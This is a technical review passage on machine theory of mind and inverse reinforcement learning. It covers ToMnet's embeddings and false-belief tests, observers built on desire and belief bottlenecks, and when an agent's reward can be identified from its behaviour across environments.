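The reward was practically useless without observations of the target combination. Gui and colleagues explain that demonstrations of each part don't necessarily cover the states that arise when the parts are combined, and they say they don't aim for transfer without any target data. Their method also needs labels for the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the task, which they divide into 20 steps using hand-written rules. Because the goal is already labelled, ConTraIRL learns a reward that a planner can use to pursue a known goal, rather than inferring which goal the agent is pursuing.

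### A reward function or an embedding

ToMnet's character embedding can also carry a preference from one map to another, but only through the prediction net. To learn how ToMnet represents a liking for pink, a researcher would have to check where agents known to like pink fall in the embedding. With a recovered reward, the researcher can compute Φ · w for taking a pink object and compare it with the value for green, subject to the ambiguities in the validity theorem. Lowering the weight on pink and planning again shows what the agent would do if it cared less about pink. A planner can also handle a much larger map than any in the training data, provided that Φ still describes the objects correctly there, whereas ToMnet would have to extrapolate from the routes it was trained on.

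The extra assumptions matter most when agents differ in more than their preferences. ToMnet could predict the different routes of blind and sighted agents with the same favourite object, without assuming that they planned well. Inverse temporal difference learning can explain such differences only through the reward, so it would probably infer that the blind agent finds it rewarding to be near walls. The designer could avoid this by giving the model only what the agent can sense, but would first have to know that the agent is blind.

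ToMnet is also much quicker with a new agent, because it only has to compute a new embedding. Inverse temporal difference learning has to train a new Ψ and w, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of agents. Filos and colleagues suggest replacing the separate Ψ networks with a single network that takes the preference vector as an input. The observer would then only have to find w for each new agent, much as ToMnet finds an embedding.

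## Reading goals and beliefs out of a trained observer

A learned observer can predict an agent well even when people can't tell what it has inferred. ToMnet stores its estimate of an agent in an embedding. Two numbers were enough for agents that planned perfectly, and plotting these embeddings showed each agent's favourite object. For neural-network agents, Rabinowitz and colleagues found that ToMnet trained poorly with two numbers and needed eight, in which they could see little structure. They attribute this to the depth of the prediction net, which can presumably work with almost any encoding, and to the lack of any pressure towards a simple one.

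Naming a network's layers after mental states doesn't make those states readable from the layers. *HiVAE* passes a pedestrian's path through three layers named after beliefs, desires and intentions, then predicts which of 3,185 points on a campus map the pedestrian is heading for. It was far more accurate than ToMnet. After a quarter of the walk, its Brier score (the sum of the squared errors in the predicted probabilities) was 0.10, against 0.86 for ToMnet, and versions with fewer layers did worse. But the layers were trained only to predict the goal and reconstruct their input. The simulated pedestrians took the shortest path to their destinations and had no false beliefs, so the "belief" layer's usefulness did not come from information about mistaken beliefs.

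### Charging for information

To make ToMnet's embeddings readable, Rabinowitz and colleagues added a penalty on the information they contain. The technique comes from Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*. If a network summarises an input X as Z in order to predict Y, the ideal summary maximises

I(Z; Y) − β I(X; Z),

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The summary should keep what helps to predict Y and drop the rest, and β sets the price of keeping anything. Mutual information is hard to compute, so Alemi and colleagues optimise a bound on this quantity instead.

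In ToMnet, the character net now outputs a mean and a variance for each of the eight numbers, and the embedding is a random draw from those distributions. The loss gains the term

β KL(q ‖ p),

where q is the distribution that the network outputs and p is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The mental-state embedding carries a similar charge. Over the first 500,000 training steps β rises from 0 to 0.01, so the network can learn to predict before it has to economise.

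For a single number with mean μ and variance σ², the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case the number is pure noise and carries no information about the agent. A number with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a divergence of 3.13, which adds 0.031 to the loss after multiplying by β. Keeping that number lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction losses by more than 0.031. Knowing an agent's character had cut the action loss alone by about 0.25, so the penalty discourages duplicated or unused information but is too small to discourage encoding important facts.

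With the penalty in place, Rabinowitz and colleagues found that four of the eight numbers became pure noise. Two others encoded the agent's species (blind, sighted without memory, or sighted with memory), and the last two encoded its favourite object. For blind agents, the favourite-object numbers were also noise, as they should be.

Species and preference occupied different numbers, although the penalty does not require this. A likely reason is that the noise in each number is independent of the noise in the others. After watching a blind agent, the observer can identify its species but has no information about its preference. The lowest-penalty way to encode this is therefore with precise species numbers and noisy preference numbers. If each number mixed the two facts, uncertainty about the preference would add noise to the species too.

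The embedding also separated the sighted agents without memory into two clusters, a difference the researchers had not known about or labelled. To find out what distinguished the clusters, they gave the prediction net the centre of each in turn and compared the moves it predicted across several mazes. Agents in one cluster go round a maze anticlockwise and those in the other go clockwise, following the walls by the right-hand or left-hand rule, two classic ways to explore a maze without remembering where one has been. The test set had only ten separately trained networks of this species, so it can't show how common each habit is.

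In a later experiment, the agents differed in how far they could see. Two numbers in the embedding encoded the field of view and three encoded the preference. The four favourite objects formed the corners of a rough tetrahedron. Blind agents and those with a 3 × 3 view were easy to tell apart, but agents with 7 × 7 and 9 × 9 views overlapped. Either their past behaviour barely differed, or the distinction didn't improve the predictions enough to be worth encoding.

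### Agents that are wrong about the map

How far an agent can see determines what it can be wrong about. Suppose the pink and green objects swap places while the agent is too far away to notice. An agent that wants the pink object goes back to where it last saw it and finds the green one. An observer that assumes the agent knows the whole map would infer that it wanted the green object.

Psychologists use the Sally–Anne test to study whether a subject understands that others can hold false beliefs. The subject watches someone leave an object in one place, sees it moved while that person isn't looking, and has to say where the person thinks it is. Infants and apes can't easily answer, so researchers measure where they look in anticipation. ToMnet's basic outputs don't include beliefs, so Rabinowitz and colleagues similarly tested its predictions of agents' behaviour.

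They used the mazes in which the objects sometimes swap places as the agent reaches the subgoal. In a specially built maze, an agent saw its favourite blue object, walked away from it to the subgoal, and would normally have turned back to the left to take it. The agents could see two squares in each direction, so a longer walk put the swap out of sight. The researchers measured the relative fall in the probability of turning back:

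[π(left | no swap) − π(left | swap)] / π(left | no swap).

The agents became much less likely to turn back when the swap happened in their view, but turned back as often as before when it happened out of view. ToMnet's predictions for agents it had never observed followed the same pattern, although its input included every swap. To predict that an agent would turn back after an unseen swap, ToMnet had to use the blue object's old position rather than its current one.

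The team then tested swaps in ordinary random mazes, where the agents' next moves again changed only if the swap was within two squares. ToMnet's predictions also changed less for distant swaps, but there was no sharp cutoff, and it still predicted some reaction to swaps the agent could not have seen. When the agents had different fields of view, ToMnet estimated from past episodes how far each agent could see and adjusted its predictions. The results were similar even when the training data contained no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute this to training on the behaviour of competent agents with limited sight, not to any special feature of the architecture.

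Because the boundary is soft, a simpler explanation is possible. A rule such as "the further away a change is, the less it matters" would produce much of the pattern without any separate record of what the agent had seen. The two explanations would give different predictions for an agent that missed a change right beside it, but in these mazes a sighted agent always sees its immediate surroundings.

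### Training on the agents' own reports

A prediction of behaviour reveals a belief only if the agent is about to act on it. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore trained the agents to report where they thought each of the four objects and the subgoal was. Each report is a list of 122 probabilities, one for each square and one for the possibility that the object is not on the map. ToMnet gained an output that learned to predict these reports, with the loss

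L_belief = −Σ_k Σ_s b_k(s) log b̂_k(s),

where b_k(s) is the probability that the agent reports for object k being at location s, and b̂_k(s) is ToMnet's prediction of it. As input ToMnet still received only the states and the agent's movements. It learned that a swap in view changes an agent's report and a swap out of view does not, and that agents with wider views notice swaps further away. The boundary was again soft.

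Rabinowitz and colleagues think this approach probably won't scale, because training requires access to other agents' beliefs, which people reveal only sparsely, and because predicting someone's beliefs about every aspect of the world is intractable. Even in this small grid, the observer must predict 610 probabilities to cover five objects. They suggest that an observer might one day compress another agent's beliefs into an embedding and query it about whatever matters at the time.

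A simulator can supply labels automatically, as the game Overcooked does for the intention outputs in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Outside a simulator, Rabinowitz and colleagues thought an observer's own beliefs, to which it has some access, might be a usable, if biased, source of labels. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (Bianco, Rigato and colleagues, 2024) tried this with an adapted ToMnet. The observer learned to predict others' intentions and actions earlier and more accurately if it learned to attribute beliefs at the same time. The benefit was greatest for stretches of behaviour that depended on beliefs, and it remained when the observed agents had a different kind of body from the observer's.

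### Information that is present and information that is used

Even an accurate belief output may play no part in predicting behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that the agents' own belief reports don't influence their policies. An agent's network computes the report and the next move in parallel from the same memory. ToMnet also computes its belief and action outputs in parallel, so changing the predicted belief wouldn't change the predicted action.

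Interpretability researchers face this problem when they use probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains that an accurate probe shows the information is present, but not that the network relies on it. The information may be left over from earlier processing.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give a clear example from a network that counts objects in simple images. They copied the activity at an object's position in a picture of two objects into the same position in a picture of one. In the middle layers, this made the network answer "two", even though a probe could barely read the count there. In the final layers, this had no effect on the answer, even though a probe could read the count with over 90 per cent accuracy.

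A probe can also combine information the model uses with information it does not. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe that detects whether a language model is processing a true statement. The researchers broke the model's activity into thousands of features and ranked them twice, by alignment with the probe and by effect on the model's answer. Only about 12 per cent of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared features changed up to 27 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 6 per cent for features important only to the probe and 1 per cent for random ones.

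By this standard, the evidence about ToMnet's character embedding is fairly good. Swapping embeddings between agents made the network's predictions much worse, and moving the embedding from the centre of one wall-following cluster to the centre of the other changed the predicted direction of travel. The belief output can't be tested this way, because no later part of the network depends on it.

### Predicting through desires and beliefs

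*Structured Machine Theory of Mind* explicitly makes predictions depend on named desires and beliefs. Doering and colleagues tested it in their simulated town, which has four places for each of six kinds of activity, such as eating and studying. All 24 places are open, but an agent may believe that some are closed. At the start of a walk, the agent picks an activity according to its preferences, then picks a place for that activity that it believes is open. For example, an agent might choose among four cafés with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If it believes that the first is closed, the probabilities become 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

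The observer first estimates the agent's desires from ten past episodes, as a set of 24 probabilities that add up to one. It then compares those habits with five recent episodes to estimate, separately for each place, the probability that the agent believes it is open. The final network predicts the destination from

[π̂, b̂, z],

where π̂ is the estimate of desires, b̂ is the estimate of beliefs and z is an embedding of the current path. It has no other access to past episodes. This is the bottleneck, and it allows a researcher to change a desire or a belief and see how the prediction responds.

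Doering and colleagues trained the observer on 2,040 walks by 15 agents, with the simulator's true desires and beliefs as labels. In one of the eight belief configurations the agent had no false beliefs, and in the other seven it wrongly believed that three to five places were closed. The tests included 15 new agents with independently drawn preferences, and two new configurations with five closed places each. The table shows the percentage of the time that each observer's first choice of destination was correct after it had seen the whole path, averaged over three training runs. A random guess would be right 4 per cent of the time.

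| Observer | Known agents | New agents | Known agents, new beliefs | New agents, new beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current path only | 44.4 | 45.7 | 42.5 | 43.8 |
| With past episodes | 45.8 | 43.3 | 41.3 | 41.5 |
| With past episodes and mental-state labels | 47.9 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 44.9 |
| With the bottleneck as well | 55.6 | 56.9 | 51.9 | 55.9 |

The third row is the matched baseline, which has the same encoders, labels and losses as the full model but predicts the destination from the raw embeddings of past episodes. The labels alone help only a little, and not at all on new agents. With the bottleneck, accuracy is 8 to 14 points higher than the baseline's. With new beliefs, the bottleneck observer is also more accurate after a half and three-quarters of the walk. After a quarter, it is more accurate on known agents and about as accurate on new ones. A summary of 24 desires and 24 beliefs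 probably makes it harder to memorise 15 particular agents than the raw embeddings do.

The full-path scores are low, given that the full path includes the agent's final position. Doering and colleagues explain that the encoder averages over every step of the walk, which weakens the influence of the last one, and that nothing marks the walk as finished. Accuracy is higher with a tenth of the path hidden, at 58.5 per cent on known agents and 60.4 per cent on new ones. An inverse planner with a rough model of how pedestrians choose their routes does far better at the end of the walk.

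The bottleneck observer's advantage over the matched baseline also did not hold in five further training runs, where the baseline averaged 25.3 per cent on known agents and the bottleneck observer 19.6 per cent. When the training data contained many more false beliefs, the two were almost equal, at 30.2 and 30.5 per cent. Doering and colleagues therefore claim only that the bottleneck is competitive on accuracy, and that its real benefit is the ability to edit desires and beliefs.

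### Editing desires and beliefs

Doering and colleagues edited desires by replacing the observer's estimate of them with a profile typical of another activity, leaving the beliefs and the path unchanged. If the agent seemed to be heading for a class, for instance, they inserted the desires of someone looking for food. They made some profiles by hand, with a probability of 0.25 on each of the activity's four places and zero elsewhere. They made others by averaging the observer's own estimates over walks with that activity, which gives less extreme probabilities.

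When half the path was visible, the handmade profiles raised the predicted probability of the new activity by about 34 percentage points on known agents and 33 on new ones. The averaged profiles raised it by about 15 and 14 points. Nearly all of the 30 possible changes from one activity to another had a statistically significant effect in the right direction. The prediction clearly depends on the desire output, roughly as its name implies.

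The belief edit marked the agent's true destination as closed and the other three places for the same activity as open. Doering and colleagues used walks to one of the agent's three favourite places, again with half the path visible. The probability of the true destination fell by 1.5 points on known agents and 2.4 points on new ones. The three alternatives together gained only 0.6 points.

These effects are tiny compared with the correct change. In the simulator, an agent never sets out for a place it believes is closed, so the probability should fall to zero. Even from a uniform guess, that would be a fall of 4.2 percentage points. Many walks come from the same agent, so the statistical evidence is also weaker than it would be from the same number of independent walks. With one average for each of the 15 agents, the fall remains clear for new agents (p = 0.0006) but is borderline for known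 ones (p = 0.052).

A stricter test is whether an edited observer predicts what an agent with those desires and beliefs would do. Doering and colleagues made the same change in the simulator, had the agent choose a destination again, and compared that choice with the edited observer's prediction.

| Training data | Edit | First choice correct, known / new agents | In the top five, known / new agents |
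|---|---|---|---|
| Few false beliefs | Desire | 9.0 / 9.5 | 33.4 / 36.0 |
| Few false beliefs | Belief | 8.9 / 8.2 | 37.2 / 35.1 |
| Many false beliefs | Desire | 18.1 / 21.5 | 43.3 / 47.2 |
| Many false beliefs | Belief | 6.4 / 7.7 | 34.7 / 36.8 |

All the top-five figures beat a comparison with shuffled destinations, but they are modest, since picking five places at random would include the right one 21 per cent of the time. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the simulated agent's new choice is partly random. It is more worrying that, in the data with few false beliefs, belief edits that closed the original destination slightly raised its probability, by 0.1 to 0.2 points. This test covered all walks, not only those to favourite places.

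### How much the belief output has learned

Overall, the belief output was correct for 76.1 per cent of places. Always answering "open" would have been more accurate, because the agents believe that about 86 per cent of places are open. Doering and colleagues prefer the F1 score for closed places, which combines the share of closed places that the observer finds with the share of its "closed" answers that are right. The trained observer scored 33.3 per cent, compared with zero for always answering "open". Doering and colleagues conclude that the observer can detect false beliefs.

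Their list of belief configurations permits a harder comparison. Training counts mistakes on closed places five times as heavily as mistakes on open ones. A network that ignored the agent entirely would therefore do best to answer "closed" for any place that agents believe closed in more than one walk in six. Nine places meet this condition, since each is closed in two or three of the eight equally common configurations. Across the eight, this fixed list catches 20 of the 26 closed entries, misses 6 and gives 52 false alarms, so

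F1 = (2 × 20) / (2 × 20 + 52 + 6) = 0.41.

That is better than the trained observer's 33.3 per cent, and almost the same as its peak of 40.4 per cent early in training. The F1 score is therefore no evidence that the observer infers beliefs from an agent's behaviour. The observer may mostly have learned which places tend to be closed. With many more false beliefs in the data, its score rose to about 52 per cent, but always answering "closed" would have scored 46 per cent on the same data.

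Other results suggest that the output isn't completely fixed. Doering and colleagues compared the outputs for the same agent and place when the agent did and didn't believe the place was closed. In most groups, the predicted probability of "closed" was higher when the agent believed it. But the difference did not grow steadily with how often the agent had visited the place in the training data. One would expect it to, since staying away from a place is stronger evidence of that belief when the agent usually visits it often.

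The destination forecast makes little use of the beliefs. Shuffling them changed the predicted distribution by a divergence of about 0.002, while marking every place as open changed it by 0.024. This pattern would be expected if the belief output were much the same for every agent. A version of the observer with no belief output came within one percentage point of the full model at predicting destinations, while a version without desires did much worse.

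Doering and colleagues reply that false beliefs affect few places in this town, so accounting for them could never add much accuracy, and that the belief output exists to make edits possible. The point about accuracy is fair, but it means the case for the belief output depends on the edits, whose effects are small and uneven.

The bottleneck has another weakness, which can also affect the desire output. Both outputs are probabilities trained partly on the destination loss, so they can carry information that their names don't suggest. For example, the final network can treat values of 0.58 and 0.62 differently, though a reader would take them to mean much the same thing. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) calls this leakage and describes extra information about the task as the main reason that networks with named intermediate outputs become uninterpretable. In Doering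 and colleagues' observer, the belief score fell from 40.4 to 33.3 per cent during training, and they think training traded some of the belief output's accuracy for a lower destination loss. That could have happened through leakage.

This kind of leakage cannot occur if the belief output is trained separately from the destination forecast and the observer rounds each belief to "open" or "closed" before using it. The current path still feeds directly into the destination forecast, however, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such bypasses as another source of leakage. The observer needs this bypass because the current path is its best evidence late in a walk, but a strong signal from the path also makes the final network less likely to use the beliefs.

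With real pedestrians, the true desires and beliefs would not be available to train on. Doering and colleagues suggest inferring desires from the kinds of place people have visited, and beliefs from changes in their routes. If some people stop using a station only after the operator announces that it is closed, the timing is evidence of what they believed before and after. The announcement could also be used to test the edits, because marking the station as closed in the observer should shift its predictions in the same way the announcement shifted people's journeys.

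## Checking whether the behaviour could reveal the goal

An observer can infer the wrong goal because it misinterprets the behaviour, or because agents with quite different goals would have behaved in the same way. Better training helps only with the first problem. When the behaviour fits several goals, the observer has to rely on which goal was more common in its training population or more likely under the designer's prior. A researcher can often spot this ambiguity before collecting any data by working out what agents with different goals would do in the available environments.

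### One behaviour, many rewards

In the extreme case, an agent gets the same reward whatever it does. All policies are then equally good, so a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the observer assumes only that the agent is optimal, no number of experiments can rule this explanation out. They therefore assume that the reward isn't constant. The problem doesn't arise for an agent with softmax choices, because a constant reward would make it act at random.

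Amin and Singh also ignore differences that come only from rescaling the rewards or adding a constant to them. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same optimal behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This holds when the agent collects rewards forever, but adding a constant does matter when the agent can end the episode. On the small grid with the green and pink objects, adding 0.05 to the reward for every move would turn the penalty of 0.01 into a gain of 0.04, and the agent would do best to wander until time had almost run out.

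Places the agent never visits are another source of ambiguity. If the agent could have gone to a place and didn't, the observer learns an upper limit on what the place is worth, as when the agent walked past the green object. If a wall made the place unreachable, the observer learns nothing about its worth, so an object there might be worth 0 or 1,000.

Reward can also shift from one step to another without affecting behaviour. Potential shaping replaces the reward r for a step from state s to state s′ with

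r′ = r + γF(s′) − F(s),

where F assigns any number to each state. (The validity theorem for inverse temporal difference learning contains the same terms with the sign of F reversed.) Over an episode the added terms are γF(s₁) − F(s₀), then γ²F(s₂) − γF(s₁), and so on. They cancel in pairs and leave only −F(s₀), provided that F is zero where the episode ends. Every course of action from s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount.

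For example, suppose an agent stands in a hall with two doors. Taking the right door gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to the exit, which ends the episode. Taking the left door gives no reward and leads to a room, but going from the room to the exit gives a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9, and F is 2 for the room and 0 for the hall and the exit.

| Action | True reward r | Shaped reward r′ |
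|---|---|---|
| In the hall, take the right door | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| In the hall, take the left door | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 |
| In the room, leave for the exit | 1 | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 |
| Total for going left | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1.8 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

Both reward functions make the left door better by the same 0.4, so even a noisy agent's mistakes would look the same under either. But they imply very different preferences. Under r′, the agent loves going through the left door and hates leaving the room.

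Suppose a builder removes the room, so that the left door opens straight onto the exit. The rewards are attached to actions, so taking the left door still gives a reward of 0 under r and 1.8 under r′. An agent with the true reward now goes right, but a predictor using r′ would predict that it goes left. A network trained only on the first layout would have had the same loss whether it had in effect learned r or r′, but a single episode in the second layout would distinguish them.

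Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a theorem that shows how much freedom this leaves. If an agent makes softmax choices, with λ for how random they are, then every reward function that explains its policy π has the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where T gives the probability of each next state and the sum runs over those states. Any function v will do. In a maze with 49 squares, 49 numbers remain undetermined even if the observer knows the agent's policy exactly.

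Restricting the reward to depend only on the state reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps square y also has a smaller one and the agent passes through it when that doesn't make the path longer. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. If the agent goes to y when y is four steps away and x is eleven, then y must be worth at least γ⁷ times as much as x, or 21 per cent as much if γ is 0.8.

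### Wanting and planning

So far the observer has known how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split a policy into a reward function and a planner, which is a rule for turning any reward function into a policy. Take the agent that walked past the green object to reach the pink one. At least four combinations account for it:

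- a sensible planner, and a preference for pink
- a planner that always does the worst thing for its reward function, and the same rewards with every sign reversed
- a planner that ignores rewards and produces this policy regardless, and a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that considers only the next reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in each state and 0 for anything else.

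They attribute completely different goals to the agent but predict the same behaviour in every state. Moving the walls therefore doesn't help to distinguish them, just as it didn't help with shaping.

Preferring the simplest explanation would count against a realistic account of a person, according to Armstrong and Mindermann. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The last two combinations need little more than a program for the policy itself, and reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the length. They argue that a realistic account is longer because it has to state the size of each bias. For instance, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the program would have to contain that fact.

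They argue that the realistic account is longer than the strange ones, but they don't prove it, and it may not be. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might use something like the person's desires and reasoning, which would make the realistic account about as short as the others. Even then, simplicity would not favour it over its sign-reversed version.

This ambiguity hardly matters for pure forecasting, since the sign-reversed combination makes the same predictions. ToMnet can make its predictions without resolving it. It matters when an assistant pursues the inferred reward function with a competent planner of its own, because with the signs reversed the assistant would do the worst thing possible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, without any assumptions, for any policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function that has not been ruled out under which that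 policy is at least half as far from optimal as the worst possible policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely hand would beat it, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think, given the odds, that her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, given his confidence, that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and the call fits both. Alice's reasoning would show which is right if we could read each step and be sure what it referred to. In practice we would also watch how she plays when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we rely on many assumptions about people when we judge her goal this way. They call these "normative assumptions" and think every successful method needs some.

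### Supplying what the behaviour lacks

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how little an observer can assume about a demonstrator and still infer its goal. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator on 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. One kind planned optimally. The others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, or overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Every kind also had a noisy version. The observer modelled the demonstrator's planner with a neural network and assumed that a demonstrator planned the same way on every grid.

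In one version, the observer learned the planner from 7,000 grids with known rewards, then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others. In another, it had no known rewards, but its network first learned to imitate an optimal planner and then adapted to the demonstrator. The table shows how much reward a perfect planner earned by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over all demonstrators.

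| How the observer modelled the planner | Reward earned |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0 |
| Assumed to be noisily optimal | 79.7 |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4 |
| Learned, with neither kind of help | 2.6 |

Observers given either kind of help did better than those using either fixed assumption. The observer given neither inferred rewards that were almost useless, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, but it was the best at predicting actions. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72.4 per cent of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 62.0 per cent for the observer that had learned from known rewards. An observer can therefore predict behaviour well on new maps and still have the goal entirely wrong, if "goal" means something another planner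 could use.

Learning the planner introduces error because the network only approximates planning. With optimal demonstrators, an exact planner recovered rewards worth 98.1 per cent of the maximum, compared with 86.9 per cent for the planner learned from known rewards. But the exact planner fell below 9 per cent on two of the noisy demonstrators. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for now, observers need to combine data with existing knowledge of human biases.

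Supervised reward inference, the method of Schwarzer and colleagues, also relies on a training population whose rewards are known. Outside a simulator, those rewards are difficult to know. A person paid for each puzzle solved presumably wants to solve puzzles, but that is still a normative assumption, if a mild one. People may also be biased in different ways on different tasks, as Shah and colleagues admit, so a planner learned from how people solve puzzles may be wrong about how they shop.

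### Watching in several environments

Once the observer has a workable model of the planner, varying the environment becomes very effective. Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can set the dynamics at will. The method takes two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other member of the pair. Its choices show which state in each pair it prefers. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and repeating it with the losers finds the worst.
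2. In each remaining state, offer the agent a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α until the agent is close to indifferent, which shows where the state lies between best and worst.

Each experiment can test all the states at once, and it halves either the number of candidates or the range of α. For 121 squares and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 21 experiments (seven each for the best state, the worst state and the gambles). The number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

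Nobody can alter a real environment like this, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who must choose from a fixed set of environments. Their greedy algorithm picks the environment in which even the agent's least informative possible response would eliminate the largest volume of candidate reward functions. It does nearly as well as the best strategy with only a logarithmic factor more experiments. They tried it on 10 × 10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With one maze, even the best of the many variants they tested misjudged some square's value by more than 5.

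*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) adds known rewards to the unknown ones, which is like offering someone money to leave a room. Their choice shows whether the room is worth more or less to them than the offer, and ten well-chosen offers narrow the range of possible values about a thousandfold. The known rewards also fix the units, so only an added constant remains unknown. If someone else chooses the tasks, the observer may never identify the reward function, but it can make only a limited number of serious mistakes, because it can already handle most tasks that teach it nothing new. With d unknown numbers and a tolerance of ε, that limit is proportional to d² log(d/ε), provided that the person demonstrates the right behaviour after each mistake.

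With only two environments, Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for agents with softmax choices. Each environment leaves its own function v undetermined, but both must lead to the same reward function. Setting the two formulas equal gives one linear equation for every state and action. Let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the transition matrices for action a in the two environments, and stack the blocks

[I − γ₁T¹ₐ, I − γ₂T²ₐ]

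for all the actions into one matrix. The observer can recover the reward function up to an added constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. For a maze with 49 squares and five actions, there are 245 equations in 98 unknowns, and the rank must be 97. Two copies of the same maze give a rank of only 49, however many episodes the observer watches.

The discount factors can differ too. A patient agent and an impatient one with the same rewards may reveal those rewards in a single environment, because the impatient agent's choices depend more on what comes first. But no number of agents is enough when the state includes something they can't affect, such as the weather. Adding 5 to every reward on rainy days changes nobody's behaviour. This doesn't affect forecasts as long as nobody can change the weather. Rolland and colleagues also show that predicting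 behaviour in a particular new environment doesn't always require fully recovering the rewards.

### When the rank condition is not enough

The rank test assumes that the observer knows each agent's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example of what can go wrong when the observer has only recorded episodes. The example uses two environments, each with a good state, worth 1 per step, and a bad state, worth 0. In the first environment, the next state is bad with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it by a small amount β.

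The rank condition holds for any β above zero because the agent has a reason to avoid that one action, but the reason is very weak. With β = 0.01, a discount factor of 0.9 and ordinary softmax noise, an agent that likes the good state avoids the action 50.2 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent for an agent with the opposite preference. An observer would need tens of thousands of recorded choices to tell them apart.

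Suppose the observer settles on the reversed reward. The agents are exactly optimal for their true reward, but they are also exactly optimal for the reversed reward in the first environment and very nearly optimal for it in the second, so the fit looks excellent. In a third environment, an agent in the good state can stay or leave, and an agent in the bad state always returns. A planner with the reversed reward leaves at every opportunity. If it starts in the good state, its true discounted reward, ignoring noise, is 5.3, compared with 10 for staying.

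Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of degree. The changes to a reward function that leave behaviour unaffected in one environment form a flat subspace, like a plane in ordinary space. The rank condition holds when the subspaces for two environments share only the constants. Even then, the subspaces may be almost parallel, in which case some change that has no effect on behaviour in one environment has very little in the other. Principal angles measure how far the subspaces are from parallel. If the angles are large enough and the recovered reward fits the observed behaviour closely enough, that reward works under any dynamics. With only one observed environment, it works under dynamics sufficiently similar to those observed.

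### Choosing where to watch next

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a procedure for an observer with a fixed set of available dynamics and a limited number of demonstrations. The observer first cycles through all the dynamics in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward function. After that, it repeats three steps:

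1. For each of the available dynamics, estimate how much the agent's behaviour there would change if the reward function changed slightly in any given direction.
2. Compare this with what the demonstrations so far have revealed about the same direction, and find the dynamics where the ratio is highest.
3. Watch the agent there and fit the reward function again.

The cycling comes first because the observer needs a decent estimate of the reward function before it can judge which demonstrations would be informative. In the example with the hall, the observer would have learned the total value of going left but not how that total divides between the door and the room. The layout without the room would then have the highest ratio.

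Villin and colleagues prove that, after the cycling phase, the loss from planning with the inferred reward shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. This holds for the worst of the available dynamics, and the rate depends on how many independent directions of the reward function the dynamics can jointly reveal, rather than on how many dynamics there are. If the observer cycles throughout, the analysis gives a bound that grows with the number of dynamics, because the observer keeps returning to ones that reveal nothing new. On dynamics outside the set, any direction that none of the available ones reveals adds an error that more demonstrations can't reduce.

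In the main test, simulated agents moved through 100 random mazes of 49 squares towards one of three goals. Choosing actively took 20 demonstrations to match the accuracy of cycling with 100, but this version skipped the cycling phase, which the guarantee relies on. The full method, which used a third of its demonstrations for cycling, caught up after about 60. In a separate test with ten sets of dynamics that all revealed the same information, choosing actively made no difference.

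The algorithm often picked mazes with no solution. If walls block every goal, the agent wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the squares it can still reach. This inference assumes that an indifferent agent wanders at random. A real agent might sit still, or follow the left-hand wall out of habit, and the observer would mistake that for a preference.

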